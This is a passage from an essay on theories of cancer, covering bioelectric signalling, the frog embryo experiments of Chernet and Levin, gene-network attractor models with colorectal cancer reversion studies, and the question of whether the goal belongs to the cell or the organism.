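Levin thinks cancer cells have escaped, or become isolated, from the signals, including membrane voltage, that coordinate the body's anatomy. The inside of a normal human breast cell is about 60 millivolts more negative than the outside, compared with about 13 millivolts in patients' breast cancer cells, according to *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*.

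In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) tested whether the voltage of distant cells affects a tumour. They injected RNA for a cancer-causing gene into one cell of a 16-cell frog embryo. Up to half of the embryos that receive such genes develop tumour-like growths. In some embryos, Chernet and Levin also gave a distant cell RNA for a potassium channel, which made the inside of that cell's descendants more negative.

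The share of embryos with growths fell by 29 percent for one cancer-causing gene and by 35 or 39 percent for another (the paper gives both figures), although the embryos still contained plenty of the cancer-causing protein. If 50 out of 100 embryos would otherwise have developed growths, a 35 percent fall would leave 32 or 33, so most of the growths still appeared.

Chernet and Levin propose a chemical explanation. Voltage affects how butyrate, a substance that bacteria produce, moves across cell membranes, and butyrate blocks an enzyme that helps control gene activity. The experiment is good evidence that distant cells can influence a tumour, but it does not show that the affected cells are again working toward the organism's goals, because a chemical that merely suppressed growth would also reduce the number of tumours.

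Disturbed voltage may be a result of cancer as well as a cause. *Cancer*, a 2026 article on the bioelectric account, concludes that cancer-causing genes disturb cells' voltage, and that in some contexts this disturbance affects how malignant the cells are.

### Cancer as an attractor

In 2009 Sui Huang, Ingemar Ernberg and Stuart Kauffman proposed that cancer is an attractor of a normal cell's gene network. *Modeling Basins of Attraction for Breast Cancer Using Hopfield Networks* explains that the cancer state exists from the start, but barriers keep cells out of it. Mutations and other changes in gene regulation remove these barriers.

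The self-stimulating protein from the discussion of open systems shows how this could work. It had stable levels at 0 and 4 units, with a threshold at 1. Here 0 represents a normal cell and the high level a cancer cell. If a mutation doubles the maximum rate at which the cell makes the protein, the threshold falls to about 0.4 and the high level rises to about 9.6.

A chance rise in the level to 0.5 units would fade in the original cell, but in the mutant it leads to the cancer state. Mutants that never have such a rise stay normal, which may help explain why so much mutated tissue is healthy. A treatment that pushed the level below 0.4 units would return a cancer cell to the normal state, even though the mutation remained.

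Kwang-Hyun Cho's group at KAIST, a South Korean university, has looked for treatments that could do this in colorectal cancer. *Control of Cellular Differentiation Trajectories for Cancer Reversion*, published in December 2024, describes a model based on healthy colon cells. It has 13 genes that can each be on or off, which allows 8,192 combinations. About 12.5 percent of the starting states led to the state of a mature cell in the colon's lining. When the researchers held three of the genes off (*MYB*, *HDAC2* and *FOXA2*), every starting state led there.

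The group then suppressed these genes in three lines of human colorectal cancer cells. The cells divided more slowly and formed smaller tumours in mice over 23 days. The three lines began with different patterns of gene activity but ended with very similar ones, close to the pattern in normal colon tissue. We would expect this if they had entered the same basin of attraction.

However, the model describes healthy cells, and mutations can change how genes control one another, so the researchers warn that the method may not work in other cancers. The results also do not show whether the cells would stay normal-like if the three genes became active again.

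Shin, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Attractor Landscape Analysis Reveals a Reversion Switch*, included cancer cells in their model. They used organoids, small pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory, from one patient's tumour and the normal colon beside it. In the model, switching off the genes *MYC* and *YY1* made the cancer attractor disappear. Both are difficult to target with drugs, so the researchers chose *USP7*, which both genes regulate. A drug that inhibits the USP7 protein slowed the tumour organoids' growth over ten days and increased the activity of genes typical of normal colon.

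This is weaker evidence for the attractor theory than it seems. Shin and colleagues picked *USP7* with the help of databases that already showed both effects in colon cancer cell lines. The experiment shows that the effects also occur in organoids, but not that the cells moved from one attractor to another. The model's path from normal to cancer is also inferred from cells sampled at one time, not from observing cells as they changed.

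### Where the accounts disagree

Selection and attractors are compatible. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* argues that gene networks limit what selection among cells can achieve, because many networks that drive division also suppress the advantage a single mutation would otherwise give. But if we treat each account as the main explanation of cancer, they predict different results in two kinds of experiment:

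| Main cause of cancer | Healthy cells in disorganized tissue | Tumour cells after a brief treatment makes them normal-like |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation and selection | Stay normal unless they acquire the necessary mutations | Become abnormal again when the treatment ends |
| Faulty tissue organization | Can form a tumour without new mutations | Depend on the tissue around them |
| Lost electrical contact | Form a tumour if the disorder cuts them off from electrical signals | Stay normal if they regain contact with healthy cells |
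| Cancer attractor | Form a tumour only if something pushes them over the threshold | Stay normal until something pushes them back |

In the first experiment, the transplanted embryos fit the tissue account best. Evidence from drug treatment is relevant to the second experiment. Huang and colleagues describe tumour cells that survive a drug without any new mutation and can become sensitive to it again after a break in treatment. A reversible cell state explains this better than selection for mutants does. Mutation and selection better explain resistance in leukaemia cells with a mutation in imatinib's target. Cancers probably differ in their causes, and the cause of a tumour may differ from the reason it later resists treatment.

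### Whose target is it?

None of these explanations settles which level has the goal. On the self-maintenance view, the goal seems to belong to the organism, because a tumour damages the body it depends on. But a cancer cell also repairs itself and makes its own parts, much as a bacterium does. By Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, it would be an agent too if it adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help it maintain itself.

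In *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, Newman, Benítez and colleagues set a stricter standard for agency. They would not count an amoeba's division if it happens automatically when the cell reaches a certain size. By the same standard, uncontrolled division would not show that a cancer cell is an agent.

Flint's definition can apply at either level. If we draw the boundary around a tumour and the tissue that feeds it and watch for several months, many different remnants left by surgery may grow back into a large mass with its own blood supply. If we draw the boundary around the whole patient and watch for a day, blood sugar and temperature return to their usual ranges after a meal or a walk. Over several years without treatment, the patient and the tumour may both die.

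All three descriptions can be true of the same patient, so a target set has to be defined for a system with a particular boundary over a particular period. In the contagious cancer of dogs, each tumour disappears by the time its host dies, so we can see that the cancer keeps re-establishing itself only if we include many dogs and many generations.
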